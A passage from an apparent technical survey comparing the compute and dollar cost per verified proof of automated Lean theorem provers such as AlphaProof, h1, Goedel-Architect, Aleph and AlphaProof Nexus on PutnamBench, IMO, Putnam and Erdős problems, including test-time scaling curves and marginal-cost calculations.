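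| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8 | 53.1 | 67.9 | 72.6 |
| IMO number theory | 38.6 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 64.3 |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2 | 39.5 | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
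| Putnam geometry | 4.3 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

Over the 360,000-fold range of budgets, or about five and a half tenfold increases, the share of IMO algebra problems solved rose by 27.8 percentage points. That is 5.0 points per tenfold increase, compared with 6.7 for number theory and only 1.6 for combinatorics. Even at the largest budget, AlphaProof solved fewer combinatorics problems than it did algebra problems with a budget of two TPU-minutes.

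It is harder to tell from these rates whether test-time training is worth the compute. In IMO algebra, going from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours of search added 3.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the next step, which introduced test-time training, added 7.4 points per tenfold increase. In IMO number theory, the corresponding gains were 8.9 points from more search and 4.5 from the step to test-time training. The fairest comparison would be with tree search on a budget of 50 TPU-days, but the supplement doesn't list one.

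The solve rate on Putnam geometry problems even fell when test-time training was added. The rates before and after would fit a set of about 20 problems, so the drop could amount to two problems.

### From TPU-days to a cost per proof

The solve rates in the table put bounds on AlphaProof's average compute use, just as the published pass@k scores did for whole-proof samplers. This assumes that AlphaProof stops as soon as it finds a proof and that a larger budget is enough for every problem that a smaller one is enough for.

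Kripner and Straka assume that AlphaProof ran on Google's TPU v6e. heise's *KI-Chips* lists that chip at $2.97 per hour on demand in Amsterdam, which is $71.28 per TPU-day.

| Budget cap | Rent for the full cap | Per verified IMO algebra proof | Per verified IMO combinatorics proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | $0.10 | 2.5–4.5 TPU-minutes ($0.12–0.22) | 16–18 TPU-minutes ($0.79–0.88) |
| 12 TPU-hours | $36 | 11–12.5 TPU-hours ($31–37) | 77–79 TPU-hours ($228–235) |
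| 50 TPU-days | $3,564 | 24–35 TPU-days ($1,700–2,500) | 234–246 TPU-days ($16,700–17,500) |
| 500 TPU-days | $35,640 | 192–231 TPU-days ($13,700–16,500) | 1,970–2,040 TPU-days ($140,000–145,000) |

At the largest compute cap, combinatorics takes roughly nine times as much compute per proof as algebra, mainly because four out of five combinatorics runs reach the cap and fail. If every run used all the compute allowed, algebra would take 689 TPU-days per proof instead of about 200.

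The dollar figures are less certain than the chip times. Google Cloud has listed two older TPUs, the v5e at $1.20 per hour and the v5p at $4.20. At those prices, 500 TPU-days would cost between $14,400 and $50,400. Google's internal costs are presumably lower than its rental prices.

None of these figures includes AlphaProof's training. Kripner and Straka list 80,000 TPU-days for the main reinforcement learning, 100,000 for automatically translating problems into Lean, and 10 for the first stage of training. At the v6e price, the total is about $12.8 million. Training adds 180 TPU-days per problem if spread over 1,000 problems, and 4.3 TPU-hours if spread over a million, which is still about 130 times the smallest search budget.

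Comparisons between provers often combine the compute used for training with the compute used to prove theorems. Kripner and Straka calculate that AlphaProof used 63,000 times as much compute as their own prover. Their total for AlphaProof includes its training as well as 122,000 TPU-days on miniF2F, at 500 TPU-days for each of the 244 problems. When they count only AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning, the ratio is 17,000. Neither ratio measures how much more compute AlphaProof would use on one new theorem.

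*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that AlphaProof scored 56.1% overall on Putnam problems, using 500 TPU-days per problem. Averaged over the successes, the failed runs add 391 TPU-days to each verified proof, or about $27,900 at the v6e price. Moalla and colleagues' agent later proved nearly all of PutnamBench for about $18 to $21 per problem at list prices.

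## Counting the cost of agents that work with the proof checker

An agent loop lets a general-purpose language model edit a proof file, read Lean's response and try again until Lean accepts the proof or the loop reaches its spending limit. A failed draft is useful because its correct parts stay in the file and its errors show what to fix. The cost is harder to calculate than for a whole-proof sampler, because one attempt can involve thousands of calls in which the model mostly rereads the same text.

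*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares correcting a draft with starting afresh on one problem from the 2025 Putnam. The system can write a solution in ordinary mathematical language before it writes the Lean proof. It reached a formal proof within five rounds when each round corrected the previous solution, but had no proof after ten rounds when the solutions were independent.

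### One pass through h1's loop

h1, the prover from Meta, starts with a Lean file that contains the theorem and a `sorry` in place of the proof. Suppose the theorem is that 0 + n = n, and the model's first edit sets up a proof by induction with both cases unfinished:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => sorry
  | succ k ih => sorry
```

h1 compiles the file after every edit. Lean returns two open goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 on the assumption that 0 + k = k. The model can now work on one case without rewriting the other.

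The model can search Mathlib for lemmas by description, pattern or exact text. It can also look up a definition or test a few lines in a separate Lean session. When the model submits the file, SafeVerify checks the proof against the original theorem. h1 forces a submission after a fixed number of turns, where a turn is one reply from the model and the tools it uses.

After a rejection, a separate model call condenses the record of the work into a summary of what Lean has confirmed, which approaches failed and which library lemmas looked useful. The model then continues from the current file with this summary and Lean's feedback instead of the full record. The prompts instruct the model not to give up just because a problem is hard, and the summarising model not to repeat claims that the problem is impossible.

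The number of passes varies widely. On a 1972 Putnam problem, h1 needed 20 edits, three short tests and one submission, costing $0.15. On a 1992 problem, Moalla and colleagues recorded 1,123 rounds of submission and summary before SafeVerify accepted a proof.

### From tokens to a bill

At every turn the model has to process the whole record since the last summary. Suppose that record grows by 2,000 tokens per turn. After 50 turns it contains 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens of input. Most of that input can come from the cache, so the bill has three main parts:

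**bill = (new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)**

These are some of the prices that Moalla and colleagues use, in dollars per million tokens. Output includes the model's reasoning.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Output price ÷ cached price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.14 | 0.0028 | 0.28 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 60 |
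| GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 0.175 | 14.00 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.20 | 12.00 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 | 60 |

Some suppliers charge extra. If a call to Gemini 3.1 Pro has more than 200,000 input tokens, both input prices double and the output price rises to $18. Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens to store text for five minutes, or $10 for an hour. h1 allows Lean up to 20 minutes to check a proof file, so the five-minute storage could expire during a slow check.

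A real example comes from 51 PutnamBench problems that h1 solved with Gemini 3 Flash and AxProverBase, another simple agent, failed to solve with the same model. Moalla and colleagues give the average token counts per problem and the share of input that came from the cache. Applying the listed prices gives these bills:

| | h1 tokens | h1 cost | AxProverBase tokens | AxProverBase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
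| New input | 4.90 million | $2.45 | 4.24 million | $2.12 |
| Cached input | 18.23 million | $0.91 | almost none | almost nothing |
| Output | 0.63 million | $1.88 | 5.97 million | $17.91 |
| Total | 23.76 million | $5.25 | 10.21 million | $20.03 |

h1 processed more than twice as many tokens for about a quarter of the money. AxProverBase writes out a complete new proof after each round of feedback, so most of its tokens are output. The choice of problems favours h1, because AxProverBase kept spending up to its $20 cap on all of them. Over the full set of 100 problems, the averages were $9.00 for h1 and $17.39 for AxProverBase.

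The range of possible costs is wide when only the total number of tokens is known. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports 7 million tokens for the company's proof of the first problem. At GPT-5.5's prices, those tokens would cost $3.50 if they were all cached input and $210 if they were all output.

Even a detailed cost breakdown may contain estimates. Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on their own machines, which didn't record how much input came from the cache. They estimated that about 92% did, based on the text that successive requests shared. At that share, a million input tokens cost 1.3 cents on average, compared with 14 cents if nothing is cached.

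### Provers with a prescribed workflow

h1 leaves the model to decide how to attack a theorem. Other developers build the plan into the system.

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that begins with a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas leading up to the theorem. Separate model runs try to prove the lemmas in parallel, each given only the earlier results that its lemma may use. If a run fails, it returns a diagnosis, such as that the lemma is false or needs an intermediate step. Another model call then revises the whole blueprint, keeping the lemmas already proved.

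Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, also builds proofs out of lemmas, about 18 per PutnamBench proof on average. The company hasn't released its workflow or said which models every run used.

Numina-Lean-Agent is closer to h1. It runs Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with optional tools. One tool produces a solution in ordinary mathematical language, which a checking model must approve three times, and another gets advice from a different language model. Liu and colleagues prescribed a workflow for only one problem, A5 of the 2025 Putnam. Their agent kept getting stuck on the problem's central lemma, and they suspected that the accumulated text was interfering with its work. They gave the lemma to a separate agent with a fresh context and a hint from GPT-5.2.

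ByteDance built Seed-Prover 1.5 around a model trained by reinforcement learning to work with Lean's feedback. The system first sketches a proof, then fills in the parts.

### What the PutnamBench figures include

Published costs for these systems are calculated in different ways, and Chung and colleagues give enough detail to show how much the method changes the result for a single run. Running Goedel-Architect on the 672 PutnamBench problems cost $294 and produced proofs for 508 of them, an average of $0.44 per problem attempted. The cost per verified proof was $0.58 if spending on unsolved problems is included and $0.21 if it is not. Nearly two thirds of the money was spent on the 164 unsolved problems.

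The table gives the rule behind each published average.

| Prover | Proofs accepted | Published average | What the average covers | Cost per verified proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 508 | $0.44 | All problems | $0.58 |
| Goedel-Architect with informal proofs, up to four attempts | 597 | $1.47 | All problems, including failed attempts | $1.65 |
| Goedel-Architect, July 2026 | 642 | $5.80 | Cost per problem | $6.07 |
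| h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 | All problems, with estimated caching | $1.21 |
| h1, GPT-5.5 | 670 | $9.17 | All problems | $9.20 |
| h1, GPT-5.5, with extra attempts | 672 | $17.86 | All problems, assuming parallel attempts stop at the first proof | $17.86 |
| Humanfia, GPT-5.5 | 670 | $44.60 | Cost per problem | $44.73 |
| Humanfia, GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 | Cost per problem | $44.50 |
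| Aleph, November 2025 | 500 of 660 | $23.39 | Solved problems only | about $55 |
| Aleph, December 2025 | 637 | $54.23 | Solved problems, including most earlier failed runs on them | about $76 |
| Aleph, January 2026 | 668 | $67.93 | As in December | about $76 |
| Aleph, August 2026 | 672 | $73.98 | All problems, except runs before a statement was corrected | $74–85 |

The first three Aleph estimates include the full spending limit for every problem still unsolved. Logical Intelligence (2025) set a limit of about $100 per problem in the first run and averaged only over the 500 problems solved. Counting the other 160 at that limit would add $16,000 and more than double the average. The second run had a $300 limit. For most problems solved in that run, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) added the earlier $100 to the cost, but it left out the 35 problems still unsolved. Logical Intelligence's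 *Aleph prover* (2026) follows the same rule for a third run with a $1,000 limit. Much of the apparent rise from $23 to $74 therefore comes from counting more of the spending on failed attempts.

By August every problem had been solved, but Logical Intelligence still excluded attempts made before it corrected faulty formal statements. It lists 28 such corrections. If every one of those problems had used up its earlier limits, the missing attempts would add about $7,700 to the total cost, or $11 per proof.

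h1's figure of $17.86 includes eight new attempts at each of the last two problems. It assumes that all eight run side by side, spend at the same rate and stop when one succeeds. If they all run to the end, the average is $20.99. Either way, two problems account for about half of the total.

Humanfia is another simple loop that starts a fresh session of a coding agent in each round and carries over only the proof file and a reviewer's comments. With the same GPT-5.5 model and 670 proofs, it cost almost five times as much as h1.

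Some systems can't be placed in the table. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), which introduced AxProverBase, reproduces a PutnamBench leaderboard with budgets in dollars, chip time and numbers of attempts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives a budget of 10 days per problem on one Nvidia H20 chip and a solve rate of 87.9%. That is at most 11.4 H20-days per verified proof, which would cost at most $273 for each dollar of the chip's hourly rent.

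*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a cost of under $5 per PutnamBench problem for a system run on a flat-rate coding subscription. The same work would have cost far more at metered prices. A subscription price is useful to someone who has spare capacity on the same plan, but it doesn't measure the compute used.

Chung and colleagues also describe their prover as up to 500 times cheaper than comparable open systems, based on their $0.44 against about $244 for Hilbert, a 2025 system. The Hilbert figure is an estimate from a smaller run than the one that produced its headline result, and Hilbert used the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratio therefore reflects differences in workflow, model and cost accounting.

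### Putnam 2025 and IMO 2026

Recent contests are smaller tests, but a model is less likely to have seen their solutions. On the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, Numina-Lean-Agent had a budget of roughly $50 each for most problems, $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5. The total is about $1,800 for 12 proofs, but Liu and colleagues say these figures indicate relative effort rather than exact spending.

h1 with GPT-5.2 solved the same 12 formal statements for $565, or $47 per proof, and spent $81.52 on A5. Setting this against Numina's $1,000 exaggerates the saving, because one figure is actual use and the other is an allowance. The systems also used different models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Numina's main model, h1 solved only seven of the 12 problems and spent $1,429, or $204 per proof.

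Results with Claude Opus 4.7 on PutnamBench's own versions of the 12 problems show how much the reporting rule can matter. One h1 run solved 11 problems at an average of $25.97 per problem. Four runs per problem solved all 12 at $105.82. Moalla and colleagues also list $29.01 for 12 solutions as the order of magnitude a lucky run could reach, but this figure includes only the successful attempts out of six.

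On the six IMO problems of 2026, all the systems in the next table found six proofs.

| Prover | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|
| h1, GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 200 turns between summaries | $8.07 |
| h1, GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 50 turns between summaries | $8.33 |
| Humanfia, GPT-5.6 Sol | $21.23 |
| h1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $54.37 |

Axiom Math's prover also solved all six, but Moalla and colleagues found no published cost for it. Because every system got full marks, these averages are also the costs per verified proof.

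### Whether the cost of a proof is falling

Vals AI tests most models on ProofBench with the same tools and a limit of 40 turns. The results as of 29 October 2026 include some large differences between older and newer models:

| Prover | Solved | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem | Cost per verified proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 26% | 704,000 | $0.78 | $3.00 |
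| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77% | 1.69 million | $1.37 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 1.26 million | $1.44 | $1.73 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 1.00 million | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 420,000 | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 339,000 | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| AlephProver | 100% | – | $9.35 | $9.35 |

Each verified proof cost 13 times less with GPT-6.1 Sol than with the older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 3.8 times as many problems and used half as many tokens, and its tokens cost 1.6 times less on average. Multiplied together, these three changes give the full factor. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost five times less per proof than the Gemini model, entirely because it solved more problems with fewer tokens, since its average token cost more.

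GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol both solved 83% of the problems, but GPT-6 Sol cost two thirds less. It used only a fifth fewer tokens, so most of the saving came from a lower average price per token. That average also depends on how much of the input was cached, so list prices may not have fallen by as much.

The 40-turn limit affects these comparisons. A proof counts only if the model submits it through a tool, which it can call only once. Vals AI found that many models used all their turns without submitting. DeepSeek V4 solved only 16% for this reason, although nearly everything it submitted was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 26%, but it solved 99.7% of PutnamBench in h1 at $11.44 per problem, so the lower score doesn't show the limit of its ability. Epoch AI notes that the ProofBench chart shows each model at just one reasoning setting, and another setting might give a different balance of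 cost and success.

AlephProver ran outside the shared test system, with a limit of $500 and 24 hours per problem. It could also prove helper lemmas separately, while the language models had to include them in the main proof. An earlier run with a $75 limit solved 99 problems. The last problem cost $113, about 12% of the $935 bill for the second run. Logical Intelligence billed Vals AI for this work, but the service isn't generally available at that price.

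Newer models could also look cheaper because they have seen more of the problems in training. Vals AI keeps its Lean statements private, but solutions to the underlying textbook and exam problems may be public. PutnamBench is fully public. Moalla and colleagues say they can't measure how much this exposure contributes.

IMO 2026 provides a better test because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out before the contest, so neither could have seen the solutions in training. Run in the same h1 loop, both models solved all six problems, but GPT-5.6 Sol cost less than a sixth as much, even though its tokens are two and a half times as expensive. This supports the view that newer models need less computation to find a new proof, but six problems with one run each are too few to estimate how fast that amount is falling.

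On the 2025 Putnam, h1's cost per problem fell by a similar amount, from $47 with GPT-5.2 to $6.84 with GPT-5.5. This comparison is weaker because the two runs used different formal versions of the problems and GPT-5.5 may have seen published solutions.

### Whether a prescribed workflow is worth its cost

Moalla and colleagues argue that developers should try a strong model in a simple, efficient loop before they design a workflow. Their best evidence comes from tests in which h1 and Goedel-Architect both used DeepSeek V4 Flash. Goedel-Architect's first result was 508 proofs at $0.44 per problem, which h1 matched at $0.46. It then proved 598 at $1.08 per problem, while Goedel-Architect proved 597 at $1.47 with the help of informal proofs.

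The first difference is negligible, and the second is uncertain. h1's figure depends on the estimated caching, and Chung and colleagues don't state the token prices or amount of caching behind their figure. Goedel-Architect also used the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro for some of the informal proofs. The results show that the workflow isn't necessary for this coverage, but they don't establish a reliable saving of 27%.

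A weak baseline can make a workflow look more valuable than it is. When Chung and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash access to Lean without the blueprint, it solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample in up to 32 attempts. h1 solved 89% of the full set with one long attempt per problem. But a simple loop doesn't always work well. In *The Three Horsemen*, Patel (2025) gave off-the-shelf coding agents a short instruction to prove each PutnamBench theorem, and the best setup found 213 proofs.

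Workflows have some advantages that these averages don't show. With a blueprint, a workflow can use an expensive model for the difficult parts and a cheaper one for the rest. The July version of Goedel-Architect combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with DeepSeek V4 Pro and proved 642 problems at $5.80 each, while h1 proved the same number with Gemini alone at $6.32 each. A workflow can also prove several lemmas at once, which may finish the proof sooner even if it doesn't reduce the cost.

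Decomposition also helps with some hard theorems. MerLean, a prover that divides a theorem into a tree of smaller claims, proved a theorem about permutation groups with Claude Opus 4.7 in a little over three hours. Eleven h1 attempts with the same model failed, at a total cost of about $6,000. h1 later proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol, so decomposition was unnecessary for this theorem with the newer model.

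On the 23 graduate-level theorems in that test, MerLean proved ten and h1 proved nine with Opus 4.7. MerLean's successful proofs cost $118.35 on average and h1's cost $43.92. Both averages leave out the failures, so the true difference in cost per verified proof is unknown.

### Research results and large formalisations

Cost data for research mathematics are much less complete. Willison (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an internal version of its Astra model solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. OpenAI released Lean material with the results, but that figure is for finding the solutions and may not include formalising them. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems at that price to solve ten, each solution would have cost $20,000.

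The largest projects are beyond what h1 can do in its single proof file, because they need many files, a way to manage the dependencies between them, and usually many agents working in parallel. Moalla and colleagues cite Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem and a separate project to formalise whole textbooks, but give no dollar cost for either. They also cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged messages over 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, they used 880,000 agent-hours, but calculating the dollar cost would require knowing how many tokens each agent used.

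Human work can also be a large part of the effort behind a proof. A mathematician and a Lean expert worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalise a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of results about integrals. They produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in less than two weeks of intermittent work. The experts wrote hints and revised the blueprint, so counting only tokens would understate the effort the proof took.

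## How success grows with the budget, and what the last proofs cost

h1's cost of $9.20 per proof with GPT-5.5 describes one prover at one budget. To show what a larger or smaller budget would achieve, researchers plot a test-time scaling curve, with success on the vertical axis and the compute used to find proofs on the horizontal axis.

### Reading a scaling curve

Success usually means the number of problems solved or their share of the whole set, which researchers also call coverage. Researchers can measure the budget in samples, arithmetic operations, dollars or hours, and the choice of unit can change which prover looks better. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 130 miniF2F problems. For any given number of operations, the smaller model solved more problems. A curve plotted against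 samples would not show that the larger model uses about nine times as many operations per sample. On programming-contest problems, the larger model almost always solved more with the same compute.

A dollar axis can show either the cap on each problem or the average spent per problem. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 cap, h1 solved 69 of 100 PutnamBench problems and spent an average of $9 across all 100, so the same result could appear at $20 on one plot and $9 on another. The average is also a poor guide to the cost of a typical problem. If all 31 failures reached the $20 cap, they accounted for $620 of the $900 spent, and the 69 proofs cost about $4 each.

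Most budget axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from $1 to $10 is as long as the step from $100 to $1,000. A linear axis can't show such a wide range of budgets clearly. If AlphaProof's largest budget, 500 TPU-days, were one metre from the left edge of a linear axis, its budget of 12 TPU-hours would be one millimetre from that edge.

A logarithmic axis also makes falling returns look steady. If a prover gains five percentage points with every tenfold increase in the cap, the curve is a straight line. But raising the cap from $1 to $10 costs up to $9 more for each problem still unsolved, while raising it from $100 to $1,000 costs up to $900 more for the same gain.

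### Why the curve flattens

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from several language models, and coverage grew over that whole range for most of them. On most tasks the curve was close to this formula:

**−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)**

Here k is the number of samples, and a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and task. When few problems remain unsolved, the left side nearly equals the unsolved share, so the formula means that this share falls as a power of k.

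Higher coverage is useful in Lean because the checker identifies the correct sample. Without a checker, most of the gain can be lost. On a set of ordinary mathematics questions, at least one of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's samples was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. With the methods Brown and colleagues tried for choosing the final answer, the score rose by at most about one point over the same range, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

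The power law is surprising because no single problem behaves that way. If each sample proves a problem with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The curve for a whole problem set is an average of these:

**coverage after k samples = the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k**

To see how the average differs from the individual problems, suppose a single sample has a 50% chance of solving one problem, a 1% chance of solving a second and a 0.01% chance of solving a third.

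| Samples per problem | Chance of solving the 50% problem | Chance of solving the 1% problem | Chance of solving the 0.01% problem | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Coverage rises by 12 to 20 points with each tenfold increase in the budget, so its curve would look almost straight on a logarithmic axis. The chance of proving any single problem goes from near zero to near one within a much narrower range of budgets. Without a cap on the budget, the three proofs take 2, 100 and 10,000 samples on average. Their mean is 3,367, but the hardest problem uses 99% of the total.

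Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out which mixtures of problems produce a power law. Let p be the chance that a single sample solves a given problem. After k samples, the prover has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and failed on those with p well below 1/k, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below any small threshold is proportional to that threshold raised to the power b, the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b).

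The exact argument treats p as varying continuously across problems. If its density near zero is C × p^(b−1), then for large k:

**unsolved share ≈ ∫ C × p^(b−1) × e^(−kp) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)**

The term e^(−kp) closely approximates (1 − p)^k when p is small, and Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average requires a concentration of very hard problems near p = 0. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is exactly 1 ÷ (k + 1), so doubling the samples roughly halves it. If no problem has p close to zero, the unsolved share falls exponentially with k.

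DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover improved far more slowly than it would in the evenly spread case. Its unsolved share of miniF2F fell from 17.6% with 32 samples to 11.1% with 8,192, so b is about 0.08. At that rate, halving the unsolved share would take about 4,000 times as many samples.

That extrapolation is only a rough guide. The formula fitted Brown and colleagues' Lean results less well than those on their other tasks. It also implies that enough samples will solve every problem. But a false statement has no proof, and a model may have practically no chance of proving some true ones. Pythia, an older family of language models, solved none of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. After that many failures on one problem, p is probably below about 0.03%, though it may not be zero.

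A small pilot run can still help in planning a large one. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculate the curve from it. On synthetic data, this method estimated b as accurately as fitting the curve directly, while using 100 to 10,000 times less compute. They have to assume a shape for the part of the distribution that covers the hardest problems, because n samples per problem are too few to distinguish success rates far below 1/n from zero.

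### What each additional proof costs

The total bill at two budgets gives the cost of the proofs gained between them:

**cost of each additional proof = extra money spent ÷ extra proofs accepted**

The extra money includes what the prover spends on problems that it still fails to solve. Applied to the results that Moalla and colleagues list for h1 with GPT-5.5 on PutnamBench, the calculation gives:

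| Proofs accepted | Average per problem | Total spent | Extra spent | Extra proofs | Cost of each additional proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588 | $5.28 | $3,548 | $3,548 | 588 | $6 |
| 642 | $6.63 | $4,455 | $907 | 54 | $17 |
| 670 | $9.17 | $6,162 | $1,707 | 28 | $61 |
| 672 | $17.86 | $12,002 | $5,840 | 2 | $2,920 |

The average cost per problem roughly triples from top to bottom, while the cost of an additional proof rises almost 500-fold. To get from 642 to 670 proofs, h1 spent about $57 more on each of the 30 problems it had not yet proved, and proved 28 of them.

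The last figure, $2,920 per proof, averages two problems with very different success rates. h1 proved the one with the corrected statement in seven of eight new attempts, but the other in only one of eight. One success in eight is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 53%, so the cost of proving that problem again is very uncertain. Without early stopping, the 16 attempts would have cost $3,970 per proof.

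Models can also rank differently on these marginal costs than on average cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 642 proofs in h1 at $6.32 per problem, slightly less than with GPT-5.5. The next 28 proofs cost about $123 each, twice as much as with GPT-5.5. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the first 467 proofs cost an estimated $0.58 each and the last 44 of its 598 cost about $6 each.

The cost of each additional proof starts rising earlier on harder problems. Moalla and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 formalised research conjectures with known solutions. h1 proved 66 with a cap of $25 per problem and 73 with a cap of $150. Including spending on problems that stayed unsolved, the seven additional proofs cost an average of at most $607 each, and at least $482 if the 27 unsolved problems all used their full budgets.

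### One long attempt or several fresh ones

The coverage formula assumes independent samples, but an agent such as h1 keeps its file and lessons as it works. A user with more money can therefore either extend an attempt or start new ones.

Starting new attempts works well when some attempts succeed quickly and others get stuck. In an invented example from Moalla and colleagues, an attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding for $1, a 10% chance of succeeding for $100 and a 10% chance of failing after $100. One attempt costs $20.80 on average and succeeds 90% of the time, which works out to $23.11 per verified proof. Running two attempts in parallel and stopping both at the first proof costs $9.92 on average and succeeds 99% of the time, or $10.02 per verified proof. This costs less because at least one of the two usually succeeds for $1, so the user seldom pays for a slow attempt.

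Extending one attempt works better than starting new ones when progress accumulates. If a proof needs $120 of continuous work, a single $150 attempt will succeed where three separate $50 attempts would fail.

*Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which Moalla and colleagues cite, found that limited context hinders long attempts and that the difficulty of verifying answers hinders parallel ones. Lean largely removes the verification problem. h1 periodically condenses its record to reduce the context problem, but how well this works on hard theorems needs to be measured.

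### Open Erdős problems

The best direct comparison uses questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 of these questions, all of which already had Lean statements.

The basic version of Nexus runs several agents that share nothing, each in a loop much like h1's with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent works in sessions, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call episodes, and starts each session from the file and comments left by the previous one.

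The full version lets an agent send unfinished goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. It also stores the agents' unfinished proofs in a shared database. Because Lean can only accept or reject a complete proof, a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the unfinished ones for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into chess-style ratings and uses the ratings to choose which drafts the agents develop further.

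The full version proved nine of the 353 statements, with a limit of 3,000 episodes per problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If every problem cost $300, including the 344 failures, each verified proof would cost about $11,800.

The basic version later proved the same nine, at a higher cost on the harder ones. This test favours the full version, because Tsoukalas and colleagues chose only problems that the full version had already solved. The basic version might have proved others that the full version missed.

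Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with the same Gemini model on six of these problems, making 16 attempts at each. All three systems solved five of the six at least once, and the next table gives their average results on those five. The costs exclude searches that ended without a proof.

| System | Attempts per problem | Success rate | Average cost of a successful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus, basic | 3 | 75.4% | $191 |
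| Nexus, full | 1 | 76% | $317 |
| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 |

The $317 also excludes AlphaProof's own compute, so the full version costs more than the table shows. Tsoukalas and colleagues didn't publish the cost of failed searches, so the cost per verified proof can't be calculated for either version of Nexus.

Moalla and colleagues also recorded the failures for h1. On these problems, a single long attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% at an average of $138 per problem, while three shorter attempts run in parallel needed $202 to reach at least that rate. Dividing by the success rate gives $167 per verified proof for the single attempt and at most $245 for the three.

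Repeated attempts still reached higher success rates at larger budgets. On Problem 152, which concerns sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, ten parallel attempts gave an 87.5% chance of success for $483, better than any smaller number of attempts for the same money. At $535, six longer attempts did best, with a 94.2% chance. The best balance between the number and length of attempts therefore changes with the budget even on a single problem, and a user can't know it before trying.

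The sixth problem, Erdős 125, is an exception to h1's advantage. It concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, as measured by lower density. The full version of Nexus succeeded in half of its attempts, proving that they don't. Ten attempts by the basic version had a 10% chance of producing a proof, or about 1% per attempt. All 16 h1 attempts ended when Lean ran out of time.

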